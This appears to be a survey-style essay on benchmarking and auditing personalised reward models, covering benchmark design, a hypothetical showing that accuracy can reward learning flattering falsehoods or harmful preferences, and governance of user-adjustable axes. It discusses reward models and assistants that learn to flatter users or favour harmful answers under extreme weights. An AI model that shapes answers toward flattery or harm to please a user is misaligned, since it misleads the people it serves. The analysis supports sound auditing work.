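A reward-model benchmark is a fixed set of prompts, each with several answers and a label for the best one. The reward model scores the answers, and its accuracy is the share of prompts on which the labelled answer scores highest. General benchmarks use labels that are supposed to hold for everybody, while personalised benchmarks label the answer that suits one user. Developers compare reward models by accuracy, but accuracy measures the reward as a whole, and an auditor needs to know about the separate axes.

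### Answers that are right for everyone

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, collected 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real chats. Most prompts have one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. What counts as right depends on the subset:

- **Factuality:** two language models independently judge the answer accurate.
- **Instruction following:** a program confirms that the answer obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u".
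- **Maths:** the answer matches the one most models reach, and a person has checked it.
- **Safety:** the answer declines a request that the other three comply with.
- **Focus:** the answer addresses the prompt, while the others respond to a slightly altered version.
- **Ties:** there are several right answers, as when someone asks for a colour of the rainbow.

The best model in the published results, an 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, averaged 84.1%. It scored 96.7% on safety but 66.3% on instruction following. Instruction following is still difficult. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) reports a score of 55.0% on that subset for a new model and 41.9% for the best of the other models compared.

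Malik and colleagues chose tests of correctness for RewardBench 2 because preference labels are subjective, and they kept the safety items conservative where users might disagree. RewardBench 2 therefore tests the part of a reward that users ought to share. The benchmark does not distinguish between users, so anyone who runs it on a personalised model has to choose a set of weights, and the result holds only for those weights.

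The Ties subset comes closest to testing taste. A reward model does well on it by scoring every right answer above every wrong one, with a larger gap between right and wrong answers than between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring right answers. The same rule could be applied to a personalised model, where it would test whether a user's tastes affect scores less than correctness does.

### One user's choices or one user's criteria

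*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) introduced PersonalRewardBench, a benchmark built from the choices of 131 Chatbot Arena users and 723 PRISM participants. The correct answer is the response the user chose. The researchers kept only users with at least five pairs, prompts that GPT-4o-mini rated suitable for personalisation, and the pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed most. The last filter favours matters of taste, but also pairs so close that the same person might choose differently the next day. Without repeated choices, the highest achievable score is unknown.

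*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) starts from users' criteria instead. Its 2,830 questions each come from a different user, with about five things that user wants the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that follows the criteria and another that deliberately avoids them. In one example, the criteria include communication with a supervisor. The right answer encourages a structured conversation, and the wrong one gives narrowly technical advice.

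Gemini 3 Flash, which had written the answers, achieved the best result, 75.94%, on questions about lifestyle and personal development. It averaged about 75% over all three topics. Ma and colleagues conclude that reward models struggle with personalisation.

### What the 75.94% measures

Most models in that comparison, including Gemini, received only a question and two answers, without the user's profile, and had to predict which answer the user would prefer. Their scores therefore measure how well users' criteria can be inferred from the question, not how well a model adapts to a user. Gemini's accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1% when it also received the criteria, so its earlier errors came mainly from missing information about the user.

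Human raters also judged the right answers to be better in general, so a reward model can gain points by picking the generally better answer. On a five-point scale, the right answers averaged at least 4.89 for factuality, relevance and helpfulness, while the wrong ones averaged 4.3 to 4.7. The gap on the personal criteria was much larger, at about 4.9 against 1.5. If the two answers had been equally good in general, the profile-free scores would probably have been closer to 50%.

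Style also partly predicts which answer is right. Ma and colleagues trained a simple classifier on how often each answer uses 150 function words, such as "the" and "of", and it picked the right answer 61% to 65% of the time. They conclude that style alone doesn't reliably identify the right answer, but several of the reward models also scored between 60% and 65% on some topics. This overlap doesn't prove that the reward models relied on style, because the classifier had the advantage of training on pairs from the same benchmark, but it makes scores in that range hard to interpret.

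More fundamentally, no two users judge the same pair of responses. A model never has to prefer response A for one user and response B for another, so a single reward function for all users could in principle score 100%. Giving each model another user's profile would test whether the profile matters, provided that the other user asks about similar things.

The two kinds of benchmark can also rank models differently. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model, the leader on RewardBench 2, averaged 68.5% on Personalized RewardBench. A 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 model averaged 70.9%, the best of the ordinary reward models that output a single score. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) lists that model at only 53.4% on RewardBench 2.

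### Personalised methods against ordinary ones

On Personalized RewardBench, four personalised methods built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged between 50% and 64%, well below InternLM2's 70.9%. But these headline figures match those labelled "without profile" in Ma and colleagues' appendix. With profiles, the best of the four, variational preference learning, rose from 64% to 67%.

The comparison is also a poor test of methods that learn user weights, because they need several past choices from each person and the benchmark has one question per user. Ma and colleagues therefore had to replace the personal weights in one method with a network that predicts them from a profile. They didn't test LoRe or PReF. Training also seems to have been unreliable, since an ordinary reward model trained on the same data scored 70% when built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama but 59% when built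 on the 8-billion-parameter one.

PersonalRewardBench gives each method the user's earlier choices, which makes it a fairer test. These are Ryan and colleagues' results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama:

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model, trained on each dataset | 68.3% | 64.3% |
| The same, with a written description of the user | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| The same, with the description and example choices | 69.7% | 62.7% |
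| Variational preference learning | 54.9% | 58.2% |
| Group preference optimisation | 56.7% | 56.5% |
| PAL | 56.7% | 54.2% |

Group preference optimisation, PAL and variational preference learning all scored lower than the ordinary reward model. Group preference optimisation predicts a user's choices from embedded examples of earlier ones, and PAL treats each user as a mixture of a few typical users. The descriptions, which a language model writes from a user's past choices, made no clear difference given the margins of error, which are about 5 points for Chatbot Arena and 2 for PRISM. The ordinary model had the advantage of training on the unfiltered datasets, which include users with too few choices for the personalised methods.

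Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested LoRe and PReF in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*. On a subset of PRISM, an ordinary reward model was 77.9% accurate, PReF 74.3% and LoRe 66.0%. They report that LoRe's released code did not reproduce its published advantage over an ordinary model, which weakens what had been the best evidence from real people. However, their reward models had only half a billion parameters, and they altered PReF so that it could score single answers. On Reddit summaries, where the raters' tastes are simpler to learn, LoRe was 82.6% accurate and the ordinary model 73.7%.

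### What personalisation can cost

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on more than average accuracy, using Reddit summaries and two synthetic datasets, PersonalLLM and P-SOUPS, whose simulated users have opposite tastes in expertise, informativeness and style. The best method trained one model jointly on everyone's choices, with a learned embedding for each user, and beat a separate reward model for each user by up to 6%. Where users disagreed strongly, the gap between the best and worst methods reached 36%.

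The average across users would hide that the ordinary reward model failed one of the eight simulated users in PersonalLLM, who agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs. A separate model captured that user's preferences, while the jointly trained one captured them only partly.

Dong and colleagues measured how much general ability a reward model loses when it is personalised, a loss they call the "personalization tax". They took a model that was already good at safety and reasoning, fine-tuned it on one user's choices, and compared its scores on the first RewardBench before and after. Scores barely changed after training on Reddit summaries but fell by up to 20% after training on the two synthetic datasets. The drop on one of these, P-SOUPS, is striking because none of the three tastes it covers concerns safety.

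Of the eight methods, this test covered only separately fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning can overwrite anything the model has learned, whereas a model with frozen axes changes only a few weights for a new user, so it can't lose abilities in the same way. It could still score a harmful answer higher than a harmless one if an axis the user weights heavily happens to favour the harmful one. Dong and colleagues' figures don't show how large that effect would be.

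### From better predictions to better answers

Whether a more accurate reward model leads to better answers depends on how the system uses the reward. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers on seven standard tests, and their scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the results. In reinforcement learning, the link was much weaker. Training with reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good language models, and results fell sharply when the reward model and the language model had different origins. An earlier study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found a negative correlation between top models' scores on the first RewardBench and the results of training with them.

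Rezk and colleagues examined personalisation through reward-guided decoding, in which the reward influences the choice of each word fragment as the language model writes. They consider best-of-n too slow for personalisation, and training a separate language model for each user too expensive. But the reward model learned to compare finished answers, and in reward-guided decoding it has to score fragments. On Reddit summaries, the researchers ranked methods by reward accuracy and by how often the combined scores still favoured the user's preferred answer. Kendall's correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.08 to 0.31.

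They then compared generated text with something users had actually written. Their benchmark, Pref-LaMP, asks a model to write a title for a researcher's abstract and measures its word overlap with the researcher's own title. These are results with a 7-billion-parameter language model:

| Guidance | Reward accuracy | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45.5 |
| Ordinary reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 |
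| LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| PReF | 51.5% | 45.8 |
| Examples of the user's own titles in the prompt | – | 48.9 |

An accuracy gain of almost 20 points in the reward model did not produce better titles, and showing the language model similar examples from the same user worked better than guiding it with any of the rewards. Yet the ordinary reward model scored the titles it had guided above the unguided ones 99.9% of the time, so an evaluation that used the same reward for guidance and grading would have made the guidance look highly successful.

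Pref-LaMP is a limited test of taste, though. The rejected title comes from another researcher's paper on a related topic, so a model can often reject it because it doesn't fit the abstract. The ordinary model reaches 85% accuracy, which suggests that the task requires little knowledge of the user. The result is good evidence that accuracy is not a reliable measure of output quality, at least when rewards are used this way, but weaker evidence that personal rewards are useless.

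Ma and colleagues claim that their benchmark predicts the quality of personalised answers, but they tested only six reward models. The rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, and correlations this large easily arise by chance with six models. The least accurate of the six came second in both tests.

### Full marks for learning a harmful taste

Suppose a benchmark contains 1,000 recorded choices. In 800, users chose between answers that differ in format or detail. In 100, they picked a flattering falsehood over an accurate answer, and in the last 100 they picked a harmful answer over a safe one. Two invented reward models, P and Q, predict these choices as follows:

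| | Choices | Predicted by P | Predicted by Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format or detail | 800 | 560 | 700 |
| Flattering falsehood over accurate answer | 100 | 90 | 20 |
| Harmful answer over safe one | 100 | 90 | 20 |
| Accuracy on users' choices | 1,000 | 74% | 74% |
| Prefers the accurate or safe answer | 200 | 10% | 80% |

P and Q predict choices equally accurately overall, although P prefers the worse answer in nine out of ten cases where accuracy or safety is at stake. Q matches P's score only because it is much better at predicting choices about format and detail. If it had predicted those no better than P, it would have scored 60% and appeared worse than P. A model that learned every harmful preference could score 100%, but one that always preferred the accurate or safe answer could not score above 80%.

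PersonalRewardBench has this problem because it uses real choices, and its Chatbot Arena users come from a population that votes heavily against refusals. Ryan and colleagues warn that personalised models will learn to tell users what they most want to hear, and recommend separate systems that check answers against strict ethical rules. Personalized RewardBench mostly avoids the problem, since annotators rated nearly all its right answers as accurate and harmless. But this also means it contains few conflicts between a user's criteria and the facts, so a good score doesn't show how a model would handle one.

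Accuracy also can't distinguish an axis that encodes one trait from an axis that mixes several. The original and rotated versions of the detail and praise axes make the same predictions, so any measure of how well the model predicts past choices gives them the same score. But raising a control for the first rotated axis by 1 would add about 0.7 to the user's weight on detail and the same amount to the weight on praise, so someone who raised it to get fuller answers would get more compliments too.

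### What a benchmark for auditing would need

An audit needs labels for accuracy and safety that don't depend on what users chose, and RewardBench 2 supplies many of them. A tester could score the benchmark's answers once on every axis, then recompute the rewards for any set of weights, because each reward is a weighted sum. Raising one weight at a time would show how each axis affects factuality, instruction following and safety. RewardBench 2's safety subset needs a supplement, since a model that always favoured refusals would do well on it. The first RewardBench could provide one, because it includes requests that a model should answer as well as ones it should refuse.

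Separate results matter because opposite results can cancel out in an average. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 27 reward models for social bias. Leading models avoided stereotypes about race and religion but favoured those about gender and profession, which made some overall bias scores look close to neutral. Scores on the first RewardBench correlated at 0.56 with avoiding racial stereotypes and at −0.37 with avoiding gender stereotypes. MRMBench reports six qualities separately, but it tests whether a reward model represents them, not how a user's weights affect them.

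The tests should also cover extreme weights, not just the average user's. Let s be a safe answer's lead over a harmful one in the part of the reward that all users share, and let d_k be its lead on axis k. For a user with weights w_k, the total lead is

s + Σ w_k d_k

If a product limits every weight to between −c and c, the safe answer's smallest possible lead is s − c Σ|d_k|. Suppose s is 2 and the leads on two axes are −0.5 and 0.3. With c = 1, the safe answer stays ahead by at least 1.2 whatever weights the user chooses. With c = 3, its smallest lead is −0.4, so the harmful answer scores higher under at least one permitted setting.

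In LoRe, where weights are non-negative and sum to one, the worst case occurs with all the weight on a single axis. Testing each axis alone therefore covers every possible user. PReF has no shared part and allows negative weights, so reversing all of a user's weights reverses every ranking. A safety result for PReF means little unless it states the range of weights it covers.

The nearest existing test of extreme preferences treats following them as success. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) trained a reward model that infers preferences from example choices in its prompt. They reversed a varying share of the examples about moral dilemmas and measured how closely the model's preferences followed. An auditor could use the same procedure on questions of fact and safety, where the model should stop following the examples at some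 point.

Other tests compare finished assistants with and without personal information. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that, in most categories of harm, assistants with a memory of the user complied with harmful requests more often than those without one, even when the memories were harmless. Detailed memories had a larger effect than abstract ones. In *CASTLE* (2026), however, information about individual students raised safety scores in all 15 areas of risk, because it helped models detect dangers that a generic question didn't reveal. Neither study varied a reward model's weights, but their opposite results are a reason to measure safety before and after personalisation rather than assume that it falls.

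## Which axes should users be able to adjust?

An audit can show that an axis rewards flattery, or that some settings of the weights favour harmful answers, but more measurement won't settle who should control the axis. Researchers and developers mostly agree that users should be able to choose the format of their answers, and that no user should be able to switch on help with making a bomb. They disagree about much of what lies between these extremes, including warmth, politics and many refusals.

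### The case for letting people choose

Gârbacea argues that a model trained on pooled choices serves an average user who may match no real person. The mismatch grows when people differ in several ways. Suppose 60% of people prefer direct answers to careful caveats, majorities of the same size agree on formality and on detail, and the three preferences are independent. Then only 22% of people (0.6³) hold the majority preference on all three, so a model that always follows the majority goes against at least one preference of each of the other 78%.

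Gârbacea calls personalisation a Pareto improvement, a change that helps some people and makes nobody worse off, because users with common tastes still get answers that suit them. This claim is plausible for format but false for a setting that harms other people. The falling safety scores that Dong and colleagues measured suggest that the user can end up worse off too.

The other argument is about who gets to decide. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) calls current practice a "tyranny of the crowdworker". Five contractors supplied half of the data for WebGPT, an early OpenAI system that answered questions by searching the web, and roughly 20 workers supplied 80% of one Anthropic dataset. On this view, a model with no personal settings is already personalised to a few people whom its users didn't choose.

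Barreto and colleagues also expect personalised reward models to include minority opinions that an average leaves out, and so help people who hold them participate more fully in public debate. This benefit depends on personalising viewpoints as well as style, so a company that lets users adjust only the format of answers gives up most of it.

### The case for bounds

Kirk and colleagues also support personalisation, but only within limits. They list its benefits and risks for individuals and society, and in several cases the same mechanism produces both. Answers that suit a user better can also make the user dependent on them, or confirm what the user already believes. A more understanding assistant can lead people to form unhealthy attachments and disclose sensitive information. Guessing people's values from a few facts, as reward models do when they compute weights from age and education,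 saves effort but also sorts people into categories without their consent.

Some of these risks grow when many people take them. An assistant that always sides with its user does mostly private damage, but Kirk and colleagues fear that if everyone had one, people would lose the habit of hearing other views and public life would become more polarised. Each person who turns up their own setting bears only a tiny part of that harm, which is a standard reason for setting a limit collectively.

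Kirk and colleagues distinguish between which behaviours users may personalise and how far they may do so. A rude or sarcastic assistant may be acceptable, while a racist one is not. An assistant could express different political views within the limits of liberal democratic values, which exclude fascism. A limit can also be a requirement, as when a company lets users choose a political slant but still requires the assistant to present several viewpoints when asked whether to legalise cannabis.

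They then divide the decisions into three tiers:

| Tier | Who decides | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Immutable restrictions | The law, with the model's provider responsible for carrying it out | Terrorist content, written child sexual abuse material, threats of violence |
| Optional restrictions and requirements | The model's provider, or a company that builds an application on the model | A house style, several viewpoints on contentious topics |
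| Tailored requirements | The user | Tone, length, formality |

No tier can override the one above it, so the provider of a popular model sets limits for every application built on it. Kirk and colleagues see this as both an opportunity and a threat. If the provider sets too few limits, people could end up using models with sharply opposed political values. Setting too many would leave applications with little to customise.

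Barreto and colleagues expect the language model itself to set some of the limits on what users' weights can do. In best-of-n, the personal reward only ranks answers the model has already written, so if those are accurate and ethical, the weights mainly affect style. This protection weakens as n grows. If 1% of a model's answers to a prompt are false or unethical, a set of 40 candidates, the largest number Barreto and colleagues tested, contains at least one such answer a third of the time, and a user whose weights rank that answer highest would receive it.

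### Is it paternalistic to fix an axis?

A developer that fixes the weight on flattery because users would be better off without it could be accused of paternalism, which means restricting people for their own good. Gârbacea makes a similar objection to unpersonalised models in general, arguing that making everyone use a system built around the majority's preferences also manipulates people, by making them more alike. As evidence, Gârbacea cites a study in which essays that stayed neutral on contested questions became nearly 70% more common after prolonged use of language models.

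Limits that protect other people aren't paternalistic. A developer can justify a model's refusal to write a threat without a theory of the user's welfare. Limits are harder to justify when the user bears most of the risk, and the usual defence of them is that people's wishes change. Gârbacea accepts that a system that satisfies current preferences too well could lock people into them by removing the friction that leads them to reconsider. In Gârbacea's account, autonomy includes the ability to form, examine and revise one's preferences.

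On its own, that argument is too broad, because a company could use it to defend almost any annoying feature as healthy friction. Gârbacea also offers a safer version, based on what users want for themselves. Many people would rather not live in a filter bubble, even if they tend to pick answers that agree with them. A system that prioritises that wish over those choices follows the user's own judgement.

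Gârbacea doesn't fully settle how to treat harm that falls only on the user. Gârbacea's principle is that behaviours that affect other people must stay the same for everyone, while those that mainly affect the user can be personalised. Under this principle, an adult could ask for frank information about a dangerous hobby. But Gârbacea's description of what must stay universal also includes content that could harm users themselves, which conflicts with the principle in the cases where the charge of paternalism is most serious.

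The charge is also weaker against the legal limits in Kirk and colleagues' tiers, which have at least passed through a public process, than against the second tier. There, a company restricts users according to its own values and preferences, and users may have agreed only to the terms of service. They can switch to another application, but this helps little if both run on the same model. Gârbacea answers that companies should set the bounds through open deliberation and let people contest them, as legal systems do when citizens disagree about values.

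### Choosing an answer and endorsing a setting

People can choose things they wouldn't endorse on reflection, so a reward model that only follows recorded choices may not give users what they want. Movva and colleagues warn that personalisation may fail to deliver what users say they want. They cite work by Milli and co-authors, and Kleinberg and co-authors' work on systems that optimise engagement for people with inconsistent preferences.

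The cover-letter example shows why more data of the same kind doesn't help. Jonas, who cares mostly about praise, picks the complimentary answer over the line-by-line review 79% of the time. He might be content with that, or he might enjoy praise in the moment but, when he thinks about the job, want it to count for nothing. In the second case, setting his weight on praise to zero moves the complimentary answer from 1.3 points ahead of the review to 0.2 points behind, so he would want the review. His choices depend on the total weight he gives praise, regardless of whether he wants it to count, so an auditor couldn't distinguish the two cases with any number of further comparisons.

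A developer could gather other evidence by showing Jonas the weight the system has inferred and asking whether to keep it, or by asking him after the job interview which kind of feedback had helped. People's statements are also imperfect evidence, but concrete statements, such as the PRISM participants' requests for shorter answers, seem fairly informative about their choices.

People's choices also depend on what a system has already shown them. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a known problem in recommender systems, where people rate only the items they have seen, so their ratings can reinforce an early guess about their taste. If a system infers that Jonas likes praise and stops offering him plain reviews, he can't choose one. Gârbacea describes a worse possibility, "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts what people want in a commercially or politically valuable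 direction. The system's aims then appear to be its users' own preferences.

These problems are much smaller when a user deliberately chooses a setting than when the system infers a weight. Gârbacea proposes that people be able to view, correct and delete the preferences a system has learned about them, and that any preference they state take precedence over an inferred one. This suggests a middle course for doubtful axes, in which the developer offers a control without adjusting it automatically.

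### What OpenAI lets users change

OpenAI publishes its rules on adjustable behaviour in the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the current version, dated 29 October 2026, rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. This structure resembles Kirk and colleagues' tiers, except that OpenAI sets the outermost limits itself and can make them much stricter than the law requires.

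In OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the version before this one, a request for help making a bomb falls under a hard rule, which neither users nor developers can override. If a user asks the model to roast them, it should generally do so, because the policy against abuse is only a default. Hard rules mostly forbid things, and there are fewer of them than defaults. In the version from the previous autumn, OpenAI (2025) said this design was meant to maximise users' autonomy and ability to customise the tool as far as is safe and feasible.

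These examples probably still hold. Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judges them similar in philosophy and in practice. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach readers what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. The bomb and roast examples have the same limitation. Few people would have got either wrong, and neither helps to decide whether an assistant should adopt its user's politics.

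Two of OpenAI's changes matter for personalisation. It retired much of its detailed guidance on style, so fewer central rules now cover the behaviours on which users' tastes most clearly differ. It also added guidance on how the model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what a user prefers. A user can stop asking for a roast, but if a model concludes from old conversations that they like harsh treatment, they may not know why the replies have changed or how to change them back.

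### Six tests for a setting

None of these sources offers a complete procedure for deciding about a single axis, but together they imply six tests.

| Test | What to do if the axis fails |
|---|---|
| Do users really differ in the weight they give it? | Leave it out, since a common value suits everyone |
| Would users endorse the setting on reflection? | Offer a control, but don't infer the setting from choices |
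| Do its effects stay with the user? | Limit its range, or fix it |
| Does it leave the facts alone? | Separate it from accuracy, or fix it |
| Can users see it and undo it? | Redesign the product |
| Can it change without moving anything else? | Keep it fixed until it can |

The first test comes from Movva and colleagues, who call a feature subjective only if its effect varies between annotators. The test about other people reflects Gârbacea's rule on external effects. The test about facts reflects advice from Barreto and colleagues to separate genuine disagreement from denial of facts when collecting preference data. The last test comes from Movva and colleagues' preference for adjusting only a few chosen features.

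Whether a developer can fix an axis that fails a test depends on the test. A developer can fix poor visibility by changing the product, but redesigning the menu won't remove harm to others, because that harm comes from the behaviour itself.

The advice to separate disagreement from denial also has a problem. Barreto and colleagues want to exclude departures from scientific consensus and from "prevalent ethical norms". This clearly excludes false claims about vaccines. But many minority opinions depart from prevalent norms, and one reason for personalising the model was to include them.

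### Five cases

The table applies five of the tests to five possible axes. It leaves out the test of whether users can see and undo a setting, because that depends on the product.

| Axis | Do people differ? | Would they endorse it? | Are others affected? | Does it touch facts? | Can it change alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists or paragraphs | Yes | Very likely | No | Hardly | Yes, in one predictive model |
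| Length | Probably | Yes, if they ask for it | Rarely | If cuts remove warnings | Only if kept apart from information |
| Warmth or bluntness | Probably | It depends on the situation | Sometimes | If warmth becomes agreement | Not yet shown |
| Political slant | In their views, certainly | Some would, some wouldn't | Yes, when many people use it | Often | Doubtful |
| Readiness to refuse | Not measured | It depends on the request | Often | Sometimes | Not as a single axis |

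Nobody in this debate objects to letting users choose between lists and paragraphs. Gârbacea counts format among the clearly appropriate targets, and Kirk and colleagues suggest that users could have complete freedom over the style of answers. They also count better adaptation to users with disabilities among the benefits of personalisation, so for some people format is more than a matter of taste.

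Length looks just as harmless, and Gârbacea groups verbosity with format. But length preferences are hard to learn from users' choices, because picking longer answers doesn't show whether someone would welcome padding. Letting users set the length themselves avoids this problem. The control still needs a requirement of the kind Kirk and colleagues describe, so that a user who asks for short answers about a medicine also gets the overdose warning.

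Opinions start to differ on warmth and bluntness. Gârbacea accepts tone as a personal matter but asks for safeguards in emotionally charged conversations and for vulnerable people. Kirk and colleagues would allow a rude assistant but worry about warm ones that encourage attachment. OpenAI's treatment of the roast leaves the decision to the user. All three positions are compatible with a setting that changes how the assistant delivers a judgement but not the judgement itself. If the second paragraph of a cover letter is confusing, the assistant should say so whether it is set to warm or blunt. If the warm setting makes it less likely to mention the problem, the axis fails the test on facts, and a developer should fix or split it. Users should also be able to change the setting easily for one conversation, since their openness to criticism depends on the subject.

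Researchers disagree most about political slant. Movva and colleagues would personalise style but not politics. Kirk and colleagues would allow different political views within liberal democratic limits, and Gârbacea would allow adaptation on value-laden topics with transparency, user control and measures against reinforcing bias. Barreto and colleagues' hope for minority voices seems to require some such adaptation.

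Part of the dispute is about whether a fixed setting can be neutral. Kirk and colleagues cite evidence that preference training made language models more liberal than conservative and more polarised on gun rights and immigration. Gârbacea cites a finding that models' opinions match those of liberal, educated Western people more closely than those of other groups. If these findings are right, a developer who fixes the axis gives everybody the same slant, and people who already share it will hardly notice. The opposing worry is about the combined effect of giving many users their own slants. Neither side has much direct evidence about reward models. Kirk and colleagues' warnings about polarisation draw largely on research into social media and search.

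There is a good case for letting users request a viewpoint and against inferring one from their past choices. A user who asks for the conservative case against a carbon tax knows what kind of answer to expect, but if a learned weight tilts the answer to a plain question about carbon taxes, the user might think the answer is balanced. The learned weight is also a record of the user's politics. Gârbacea notes that systems can predict political views from preferences that seem innocuous, and the sustainability feature in Community Alignment, which varies with annotators' politics, shows how an axis with a harmless name could reveal them. Relying on requests doesn't fully answer Barreto and colleagues, because people with unusual views would have to keep asking for what the majority gets by default. A visible, lasting setting, combined with a requirement to mention other views, would reduce that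 burden, but nobody has shown how it would affect polarisation.

Readiness to refuse shouldn't be one setting, because it covers at least three kinds of refusal. In some cases, a model needlessly declines a harmless request that sounds dangerous. Developers should correct these refusals for everyone, because no user wants them. Other refusals protect third parties, and all the positions keep them fixed. A third kind concerns requests such as explicit fiction for adults, or frank information about risks that only the user would run. Under Kirk and colleagues' scheme, the company may permit or forbid these requests where they are legal, and the user chooses within what it permits. Gârbacea's principle about external effects would leave more of these choices to the user, while the wording about content that harms users would fix them.

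A single slider would handle all of these requests badly, because someone who turned it down to get explicit fiction might also get fuller answers about weapons. Separate permissions for particular kinds of content would be easier to understand and test, and a company could grant one without granting the others.

### What one low-risk setting is worth

Movva and colleagues' experiment with a personal weight on paragraphs versus lists shows how much one harmless setting can add. They predicted choices with

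P(annotator a chooses A) = σ(α + (β + δ_a) · z + γℓ)

Here z lists the differences between the two answers on the 32 features from Community Alignment, β holds the weights common to all annotators, δ_a holds annotator a's personal adjustments, and ℓ is the difference in length. The researchers set every entry of δ_a to zero except the one for paragraphs versus lists, so the model could not learn an annotator's personal preferences about features such as sustainability or spiritual reflections.

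β was fitted on annotators with fewer than 100 recorded choices, and the single adjustment was then estimated for each annotator with 100 or more. The prior on each adjustment is a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ, the spread already estimated for that feature across annotators.

τ determines how soon an annotator's own choices outweigh this assumption. The assumption contributes information equal to 1/τ², and each comparison adds p(1 − p)z², where p is the predicted chance of choosing the first answer. For paragraphs versus lists, τ is 0.42, so 1/τ² is 5.7. A pair that differs by one standard deviation adds about 0.24, so about 23 such pairs match the starting assumption. A pair that differs by three standard deviations adds about 1.7, so three or four are enough. This fits Movva and colleagues' finding that, with few conversations, picking those with the greatest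 contrast between prose and lists gave larger gains than picking at random. For outdoor activities, where τ is 0.07, it would take more than 800 pairs that differ by one standard deviation. The method therefore builds in a version of the first test, because it hardly personalises a feature on which people agree.

The gain in accuracy was statistically significant but small, reaching 1.1 percentage points of AUC with 16 conversations. It is also an average over all annotators and pairs, including people with ordinary tastes and pairs of similarly formatted answers, where the setting makes no difference.

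Personalising the weight on prose makes a large difference for a few people. Suppose an annotator has a weight of +0.5 on prose, while the average is −0.37. If one answer is three standard deviations further towards prose and the two are otherwise equal, this annotator picks it 82% of the time, while the model with average weights predicts 25%. An assistant that follows the average would give this person the wrong format in about four out of five such cases. In the fitted distribution, only about 2% of annotators like prose this much, so even serving them perfectly would barely change the overall score.

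Movva and colleagues concede that personalising everything may gain more. It is unclear how much more. Gârbacea cites improvements of 15% to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised text tasks. But the results for PRISM's real participants are less encouraging, and Rezk and colleagues could not reproduce the large gain reported for LoRe. These studies use different datasets and measures, so their results can't be compared directly with the 1.1 points. Still, they suggest that a company that personalises only format may give up less accuracy than the simulated results imply.

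Some of the accuracy it gives up may not be worth having, since a model also becomes more accurate by learning that a user rewards false reassurance. But people whose values differ from the majority's have the most to gain from wider personalisation. They could benefit greatly even if the average gain is small, as the annotators who love prose do.

Based on the experiment, Movva and colleagues suggest that developers find the features on which people differ, decide which are acceptable to personalise, and collect choices aimed at those. The experiment tested only how well recorded choices could be predicted, so before adding a second setting, a developer would also want to give people answers in their preferred format for a few weeks and ask whether they would keep it.

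## How can one axis be held fixed while others stay adjustable?

A company might let users set how detailed its answers are, but not how much praise they contain. The simplest way to enforce this is to offer a control for detail and give everyone the same weight on praise. This fixes how much praise counts towards the reward, but users who ask for more detail may still get more flattering answers.

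### Fixing or capping a weight

In PReF or a reward-feature model, a developer can replace every user's weight on praise with one constant, or limit it to a range. This is harder in LoRe because its weights must sum to one, so with only two axes, fixing the weight on praise would also fix the weight on detail.

Fixing the weight on the praise axis controls praise only if that axis captures all of it. Many sets of axes make the same predictions, so an axis labelled "detail" may also encode some praise, and adjusting detail would then change praise too.

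A user's taste for praise can also affect a system with a fixed praise weight if the system infers the detail weight from the user's choices. Suppose the differences between answers in detail and in praise each have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.6. Jonas's true weights are 0.2 on detail and 1 on praise. If the developer fixes his praise weight at zero, the detail weight alone has to account for his choices, and its fitted value is about 0.7. Jonas then gets much more detail than he wants because he likes praise. Asking him how much detail he wants would avoid this.

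### A shared term with a constant weight

Instead of locking a learned axis, a developer can add a hand-built feature for safety or accuracy. Barreto and colleagues expect such features to be easy to add to their model, but they don't test any. If the developer gives the feature the same weight for everyone, the reward becomes

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y) + c · s(x, y)

where s is the hand-built score and c is its constant weight. A large enough weight on detail can still outweigh a safe answer's lead on s, so the constant weight protects users only if the developer also caps the adjustable ones.

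*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with adding a safety reward, learned from many people's choices, to the reward for a new task. The relative weight of the two rewards needs careful tuning, especially when their scales differ. The safety reward may also include some people's personal preferences, which then affect everyone.

### When detail brings praise with it

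Now suppose the reward model measures detail and praise perfectly, and the two have a correlation of 0.6 across the language model's answers. Answers that are one standard deviation more detailed then contain, on average, 0.6 standard deviations more praise. The table shows the detail and praise of the answer best-of-16 would pick, in standard deviations above the average answer, if the two traits are jointly normal.

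| Score used to pick the answer | Extra detail | Extra praise |
|---|---|---|
| Detail | 1.77 | 1.06 |
| Detail − 0.6 × praise | 1.41 | 0 |
| 2 × detail − 0.6 × praise | 1.69 | 0.62 |

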